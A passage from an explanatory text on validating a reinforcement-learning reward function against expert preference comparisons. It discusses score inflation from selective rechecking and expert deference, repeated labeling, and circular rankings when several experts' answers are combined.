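| After correcting mistakes among the discordant pairs | 82 | 18 | 0.64 |
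| After also giving way on half of the remaining disagreements | 91 | 9 | 0.82 |

The third score is slightly too high because two mistakes agreed with the reward, so nobody rechecked them. The fourth is far too high because the expert deferred to the display. A fairer recheck would mix discordant pairs with concordant ones and hide which were which.

Repeating every comparison would catch more mistakes. If an expert mislabels one pair in ten independently each time, the two answers will differ for 18% of pairs, and both will be wrong for only 1%. But it doubles the work and doesn't catch consistent differences, since someone who judges by regret would probably give the same answer twice.

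Asking several experts can also show whether they share a preference. Muslimani and colleagues mention this setting as future work, and neither of their studies with practitioners tested it. Combining the experts' answers into one ranking could hide differences between them or fail to produce a consistent ranking. For example, if three experts rank three trajectories as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is circular even though each expert's ranking is consistent.

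It would be better to calculate a TAC and draw a ranking plot for each expert separately. If a pair is discordant for every expert, the reward function is the first thing to check. If it is discordant for only one, the practitioner should ask that expert about it before changing a weight.
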